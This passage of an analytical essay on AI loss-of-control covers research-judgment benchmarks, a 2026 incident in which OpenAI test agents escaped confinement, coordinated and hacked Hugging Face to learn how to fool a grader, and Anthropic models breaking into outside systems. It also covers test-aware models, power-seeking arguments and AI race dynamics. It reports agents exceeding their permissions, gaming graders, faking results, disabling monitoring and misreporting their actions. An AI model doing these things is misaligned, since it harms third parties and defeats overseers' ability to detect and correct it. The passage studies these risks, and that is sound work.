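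*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each scored at least two points apart by the same researcher with strong confidence. Models had to pick the proposal that researcher preferred, so guessing would be right half the time.

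Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models they compared, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the other 18 scored within the range expected from chance. Even Fable 5's result could be luck. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been between a third and a half. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real judgment.

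The test gives little sign that progress in agents' other work has brought a similar gain in this skill. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place them at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

The test measures agreement with researchers who often disagreed among themselves. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, and they reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues had removed the close and uncertain cases. They had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers may also be wrong, and nobody yet knows which of the proposals would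 have worked.

Other tests support the idea that AI's judgment lags behind its technical skill. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature with a 2025 cutoff. Experts compared proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were written by AI. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in likelihood of success. People who have to approve such proposals quickly may therefore be swayed by the presentation and overestimate their chances.

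*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested how well models choose between directions partway through long tasks. Models with higher scores on a standard coding benchmark tended to choose better, but those scores explained only 39% of the differences in judgment between 11 models.

Poor judgment matters more in safety research than in most fields, because a mistaken plan can look like a success. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry that AI will produce convincing research containing errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then build the next model, wrongly confident that they could control it. The paper sets aside deliberate sabotage by the AI systems doing the research. It also sets aside the possibility that nobody finds a solution, since people would at least know they had failed.

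Faster research doesn't solve this. Suppose AI writes 100 safety plans, of which ten are sound, and a judge is right about each plan 60% of the time. The judge approves six of the sound plans and 36 of the unsound ones, so only one in seven approved plans is sound. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the share rises to a little over one in four. For nine out of ten approved plans to be sound, the judge would have to be right almost 99% of the time. These proportions would be the same if AI wrote 1,000 plans. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues avoided this problem because benchmarks were used to score their work.

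### When the lag premise would be true

The lag premise says that the means of keeping control will take longer to develop than AI that could escape it. Slow governments alone don't make it true. Access limits and other lasting rules also have to fail once AI is that capable, and the work needed to replace them has to be hard for AI to speed up.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the kind of work. Take the invented case in which dangerous AI is five years away and a solution to the control problem is eight. If AI doubles the pace of AI research, the five years become two and a half. Let f be the share of the safety work that a computer can check, and suppose AI makes that share ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest. The time to a solution is then

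C = 8 × (1 − f + f/10) years.

If half the work is checkable, C is 4.4 years, and the solution comes almost two years late. If 80% is checkable, C is 2.2 years, and the solution comes in time. It comes just in time when f, the checkable share, is about 76%. Even if AI did all the checkable work instantly, f would have to be at least 69% for the solution to come in time.

Nobody has measured f. Chen and colleagues note that their approach can't work on failures that have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to attract attention. These are also the failures most likely to surprise a developer. But f can grow when researchers turn a vague worry into a good test, because AI can then speed up work that used to depend on judgment. Models may also become better judges, and Baig and colleagues think future ones could match researchers on their test. Fable 5 already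 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

The evidence so far favours the lag premise, but not by much. AI has clearly sped up its own development and is good at repairing known faults in models, but there is little sign yet that it can tell a sound safety plan from one that is merely plausible. In the announcement that ptd quotes, OpenAI says it tracks how much its models accelerate AI research partly because progress could outrun safeguards and human oversight. It also says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to reach its "High" threshold for that ability. The premise would look much weaker if access limits kept holding against models like this one, because people would then have more time to do the slow part of the work themselves.

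## What the incidents of 2026 show about control

Access limits failed badly in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confinement and broke into Hugging Face's computers. People who think control is already gone cite this episode. It also provides evidence about the conflict premise, because investigators could read what the agents wrote as they decided what to do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

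The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a piece of software and bring back a "flag", secret data that proves it got in. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off safeguards that its public products have. It gave the agents no direct internet access and meant to keep them from communicating with each other.

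Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of them the intended flaw can't be used to break in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place where it could leave notes for other agents, and asked for help. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered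 for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the group.

On 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

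### What the agents wanted

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and said they had gone to Hugging Face for the test's answers. METR found that most of the agents instead seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without the intended attack, but they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they got each flag.

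METR had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60 as mainly trying to understand the grader and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely, and the two aims often overlap. OpenAI's version of the test had no check that would have stopped the agents from passing by submitting the flags they already had.

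Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, saying this would be manipulating a real person. In its search, METR found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none did.

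### How people found and stopped it

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed, but the significance didn't reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert and decided the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Caused an outage | OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
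| 8 July | Set up new message boards | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, not knowing whose agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation |
| 20–25 July | | OpenAI connected the two cases, stopped the test and shut down the research model |

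OpenAI took about eight weeks from first noticing the forbidden messages to stopping the test. Most of that time passed before the people in charge understood what was happening. Once they did, they shut down the research model within days, although another version of it turned up on 29 July. In the terms of Chin and colleagues' control loop, OpenAI could act but sensed too little. It had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on this test. OpenAI estimated that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

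Hugging Face responded faster, partly by using AI. An AI system helped flag the intrusion, and others reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack data, so it used an open-weight model instead.

Partial repairs didn't last. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, and the agents had a replacement two days later. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. OpenAI had to rebuild the whole cluster.

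Nobody has fully explained why the attack faded when it did. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them. When Hugging Face locked out the rest, some treated the lockout as a service outage and waited for it to end. So we can learn little from the episode about how hard such agents would resist a deliberate attempt to shut them down.

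METR's account has weaknesses. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had AI agents read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR can't rule out that the model misled the investigators. At least 96 transcripts contained results that the agents under investigation had faked, apparently all in small trials of ways to fool the grader. OpenAI's technical report says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless METR and OpenAI examined different records. METR also agreed not to examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's network, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

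### Investigations and a lawsuit

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama later subpoenaed the company, as the state's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

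California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

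According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. The incidents could all count as losses of control under the UN panel's definition, but none may meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter one.

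### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, the earliest in April. WTOP's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

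Anthropic's models had instructions to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a flag. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, so the models had unintended internet access. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing* that none of them deliberately tried to escape, and that the most advanced one stopped when it recognised that it was on the real internet.

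The three cases are weak evidence for the conflict premise, because the models were doing roughly what their instructions said, but to the wrong targets. They are stronger evidence of poor oversight, since the first break-in went unnoticed from April until late July. Anthropic found it only because a competitor's agents had done something worse.

### A threshold crossed or a badly designed test

Gardels writes that the Hugging Face break-in turned a theoretical worry into a real one. He connects it to Russell's loss-of-control transition, after which AI systems achieve whatever they are pursuing. The agents did not achieve their objective, which was to pass the test. By 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to fool the grader, and none of their work raised their scores.

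Others see a test with badly specified goals. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusual persistence and bad influence from other agents. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. Even Bonta, who is suing the company, dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

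This second interpretation is better supported, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because a badly specified goal is a standard way to end up with a misaligned system. In the transcripts, agents discussed whether the attack was authorised and then went ahead, which doesn't fit Fortune's suggestion that the AI didn't know it was hacking. The conditions that led to the attack aren't rare, since companies want persistent agents that work well together, and some of the jobs they give those agents will turn out to be impossible.

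Only a small percentage of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched attacked Hugging Face, but that is less reassuring because the agents did not work separately. If 1,200 agents share a message board and nine out of ten refuse to do anything unauthorised, the other 120 can still attack and share whatever they learn. In July, hundreds of agents changed course after one posted a method that worked.

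Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she personally saw the incident as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The incident also strengthened calls to slow AI development.

### Whether capable systems would seek power

The conflict premise is about future systems, so it needs a reason to expect more of this behaviour as AI improves. The usual reason is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and access, and harder to achieve after someone has switched you off. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it for idealised agents that always choose the best available action.

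A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose among n others. If the agent's goal ranks all n + 1 outcomes in random order, its favourite requires staying on with probability

P = n / (n + 1).

With nine possible outcomes besides shutdown, the agent avoids shutdown 90% of the time. It does this without a survival instinct, because most of the outcomes it might want require it to stay on.

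The argument's weak point is its assumption that an AI's goals are random. Developers don't choose goals at random, and a system trained to finish a job and stop may prefer stopping to any other outcome. Gathering resources also takes effort and risks discovery, so it makes little sense for a small task. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted random goals for the sake of argument. He found that such agents would lean towards keeping their options open and their goals unchanged, but he found no general bias towards acquiring resources. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

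The July agents behaved partly as the argument predicts. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents showed broad interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, often without a clear idea of how these would help. But some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, reasoning that their scores were already beyond saving. An agent that wants only a passing grade has no reason to keep running once it is sure to fail. These agents sought power in pursuit of a narrow goal, and some were willing to end their own runs for the same reason. If future systems are like them, the danger depends heavily on how large their tasks are and whether they treat the limits on those tasks as binding.

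### Better results from models that suspect a test

Later models have done much better in tests. In November Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox (an isolated computer) with deliberate gaps that a model could exploit. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). If that improvement carries over to real work, developers can within months train away much of the behaviour seen in July.

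But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. In a British government test, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the measured rate of bad behaviour is

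measured rate = (1 − s) × r,

where s is the share of scenarios in which it suspects a test and r is its rate of bad behaviour in the others. With r still at Mythos 5's 39%, a model that suspected a test 92% of the time would score 3.1%. The result alone can't distinguish a reformed model from an unchanged one that has become better at spotting tests.

There are reasons to think the improvement is at least partly real. A model can consider that something might be a test without believing it or behaving differently because of it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 voices more suspicion. Suspicion also doesn't always improve behaviour. The agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face because they knew they were taking a test.

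Evidence from agents at work is less encouraging. Bonta notes in his complaint that in October OpenAI reported finding agents in use inside the company that could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. That is more serious than cheating on a test, because OpenAI's main failure in July was not noticing in time.

### How far the incidents go

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February before any of these break-ins, found that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at levels that could enable one. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. Since then, agents have escaped confinement, coordinated in the hundreds and gained administrator access to parts of two companies' networks, so "early signs" now understates what AI can do.

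The judgment about loss of control has held up better. The July agents broke out and used outside computers to store files and relay commands, but neither METR nor OpenAI describes them copying their own model to any of them. The agents still depended on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting those machines down.

The incidents therefore support a modest form of the conflict premise, that capable agents will sometimes knowingly cross limits their operators have set, even for a trivial reward. They also show that people may not stop such agents until weeks after the first warning. They don't show that the agents would fight to keep power, or that people have lost the ability to stop them. Anthropic found its three cases because it went back and looked, so nobody knows how many others there have been.

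## Whether AI development can be slowed

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, so an AI company can slow down at least briefly. The claim that AI development can't be slowed is about delays long enough for the means of control to catch up. Its supporters usually argue that competition makes such delays impossible.

### Two kinds of race

Stuart Russell calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, and so does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. In each cell below, the first number is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are invented.

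| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Some company leaders describe different preferences. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". A company might prefer stopping together to racing ahead alone because the winner could end up with a system it can't control. Lowering the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an *assurance game*.

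| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is now stable because neither company gains by breaking it, but mutual racing is also stable because neither wants to be the only one holding back. A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. If p is the probability that B holds back, A can expect 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from racing, so holding back is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives A 1 + 3p, which is always more than 3p, so A does better by racing however much it trusts B.

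Verification therefore matters more in the assurance game, because A has good reason to slow down once it can see that B has. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, A would still race unless racing carried a penalty. Companies that compete for years can punish a cheat by resuming the race, but only if they detect the cheating.

The trust needed can be very high. If falling behind is ruinous, so that a company holding back alone gets −4 instead of 0, p has to be above five sixths. There are also more than two companies, and if A has five rivals that each independently have a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59%.

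A company's promise to stop if everyone else stops doesn't show whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma. A company in that position also wants its rivals to stop, so it might make the same promise and then break it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, calls Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse. Restraint that puts a company at a disadvantage before its rivals have agreed to anything is better evidence.

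### Amodei's proposal

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement that Jack Clark reproduced in his newsletter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

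By September, some researchers were publicly criticizing the AI companies they had worked for. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The Korea Times reports that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

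On 12 September, days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet.

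Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to keep training models, but slowly enough to make them safe.

His plan has three steps.

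- *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like an employee's. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, passes and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.
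- *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The US government would have to exempt such talks from antitrust law.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* lists four levels, from banning plainly dangerous uses, through joint testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to a general slowdown or pause. Amodei doubts that the last is possible soon.

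Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Infobae points out that this lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't slow it down.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Jensen Huang also rejected the warnings. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train AI and could sell fewer of them if development slowed. The Tribune's *TechTonic* reports that he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

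Trump and Huang nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and OpenAI's president. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. A company could keep all four promises without slowing AI development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method.

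### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic has partly kept its promise on embedded evaluators. It has begun working with them, but Mowshowitz, who calls the commitment excellent, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving them fully employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable.

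Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive called for a slowdown. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. Anthropic is delaying only one part of its work, which probably slows it less than a full six-week stop would.

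Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic postponed something. The company meanwhile kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay.

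Russell expects investors to fire a chief executive who holds back the next model until the control problem is solved. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced a six-week delay in training its latest model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence against Russell, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and the delay is a far smaller sacrifice than the one he describes.

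### Stopping a release and stopping development

Companies and the US government both held back AI in 2026, but at different stages.

| Period | Who decided | What they stopped | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | US Commerce Department | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release |
| July and August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning and its largest planned training run | Development |
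| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Development |
| September | OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release |
| November to January | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | Development |

The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic suspended both models entirely to comply, according to Fortune (2026). Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reports that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary framework for showing the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

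The US government can therefore use its existing powers to take a leading company's best models off the market. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so the removal didn't halt its research for long, if at all.

OpenAI voluntarily withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and that it went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

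Withholding a model protects customers and makes misuse harder, but the company can still use the model to write code and run experiments. The company may have more chips for research if it isn't serving the model to millions of people, although lost revenue would eventually leave it less money for chips. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that a model can do damage before its release.

The pauses in training did affect development. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable systems in September after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. It later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it decides on such pauses without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). An assurance game would create the same difficulty. But every pause in training on the list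 was the company's own decision, so these cases don't show that a government could impose one.

Amodei wants a law that would give government agencies or licensed outsiders the power to block the training of models as well as their release. It would also make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. The wait would limit each company to about four to six generations a year, however good its models became at research. It would have little effect while each generation takes many months anyway, but a large effect if each model began to speed up the development of the next in a runaway loop. Enforcing it would require checking what companies were using their newest models for.

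### Checking that a rival has slowed down

OpenAI's leaders want companies to agree on capability limits and raise them only as safeguards improve. Pachocki proposed the idea on 22 November, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he didn't say where the first limit should be. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on it eight days later. They named nobody to verify compliance and no penalty for breaking the limits, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The proposal therefore lacks what matters most in an assurance game, which is a way for each company to be confident that the others will comply.

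Antitrust law may prevent companies from agreeing on any limits. Competitors that jointly delay their products can look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern about this inside the laboratories. A government could remove the obstacle with an exemption, but governments have a harder verification problem.

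The nuclear powers faced that problem during the Cold War. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei compares his speed limit on self-improvement to the later SALT agreements, which capped missile launchers. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

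Evaluators embedded in the laboratories could tell the difference if they had enough access. Counting chips would be less intrusive, but algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, so a company could keep improving its models under a fixed limit on chips. An agreement may therefore need inspectors inside both American and Chinese laboratories, which would be much harder to arrange than satellite photography.

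### Profitable technologies that people restrained

Countries have restrained a profitable technology before, although pessimists sometimes claim that nobody ever has. Manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators and spray cans until research showed that these chemicals damaged the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, countries almost entirely stopped producing them.

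CFCs were easier to restrain than AI in some ways. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Cheating could also be detected from a distance by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that such measurements showed new emissions of one banned CFC. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

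Leaded petrol shows how restraint can fail. In 1924 workers making the lead additive died of poisoning, and the manufacturer suspended sales the next year. It resumed them in 1926 after a government-appointed committee found no good grounds for a ban, though nobody had used the pause to settle whether long-term exposure was safe. The United States didn't begin phasing out leaded petrol until the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

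Biologists made better use of a pause in 1974, when leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, scientists met at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety rules and allowed most of the work to resume. As with frontier AI today, only a few laboratories could do the experiments, but those laboratories had much less money at stake.

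The historical claim is therefore false, though none of these cases closely matches AI. CFC manufacturers could earn money from a safer product that did the same job. AI companies have no such substitute for a more capable model, but under a slowdown they could still sell their existing models.

### Waiting for a disaster

Some people expect governments to act only after a catastrophe, as happened with nuclear power after Chernobyl. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after the accident, and Italy closed all its reactors, although their designs differed from that of the one that exploded. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, in the Indian Express, warns that governance often fails by "waiting for spectacular harm".

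The events of 2026 partly contradict this view. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did little economic damage, yet it led to pauses in training, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. It has not yet led to a federal law that limits the pace of development. The Straits Times expects renewed efforts to regulate AI after the Democrats' victories in November's midterm elections, and says a clash with Trump, who opposes broad restrictions, is possible.

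Relying on a disaster to produce a law would be dangerous even if it worked. The disaster would have to be bad enough to change politicians' minds, but not so bad that people couldn't regain control. If AI progress is fast, there may be little time between the first disaster of that size and one people can't recover from.

### Objections to slowing down

Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year delay could lead to many deaths that new treatments would have prevented. But the harm may be smaller than the length of the delay suggests, because clinical trials and slow adoption also hold back new treatments, and doctors could keep using existing models in the meantime.

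Others worry about who would control the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the present race is likely to turn out badly, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the company proposing it is winning. Established companies can often bear the cost of strict rules more easily than new ones can. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Government control is also risky, because officials who can block a model without publishing their criteria can favour companies they like. Fortune describes the administration's restrictions this summer as having few rules and little transparency.

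The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. To protect that lead, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and prevent Chinese companies from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. That might give American companies more time, but it could also make China less willing to cooperate. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times, which called his plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

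The New Indian Express describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a two-player race in which the leader wants to pause but the follower would use a pause to catch up. The follower stops racing when it comes to see losing control as more harmful. Cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. Sharing evidence about incidents might therefore do more than export controls to produce an agreement. Xi Jinping warned in July that AI must not evade human control, and in September the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China. If both governments really fear losing control more than losing the race, they are in an assurance game. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he, at least, sees it differently.

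The size of the American lead over China limits how long the United States can delay dangerous AI on its own. Suppose the lead is nine months and Chinese developers keep their present pace. If American companies stop completely, China catches up in nine months. If they continue at half speed, China catches up in 18 months, by which time the American companies have lost nine months of progress. Either way, dangerous AI arrives at most nine months later. Amodei's estimate of the lead therefore allows a delay of six to 12 months, but he hopes for one or two years.

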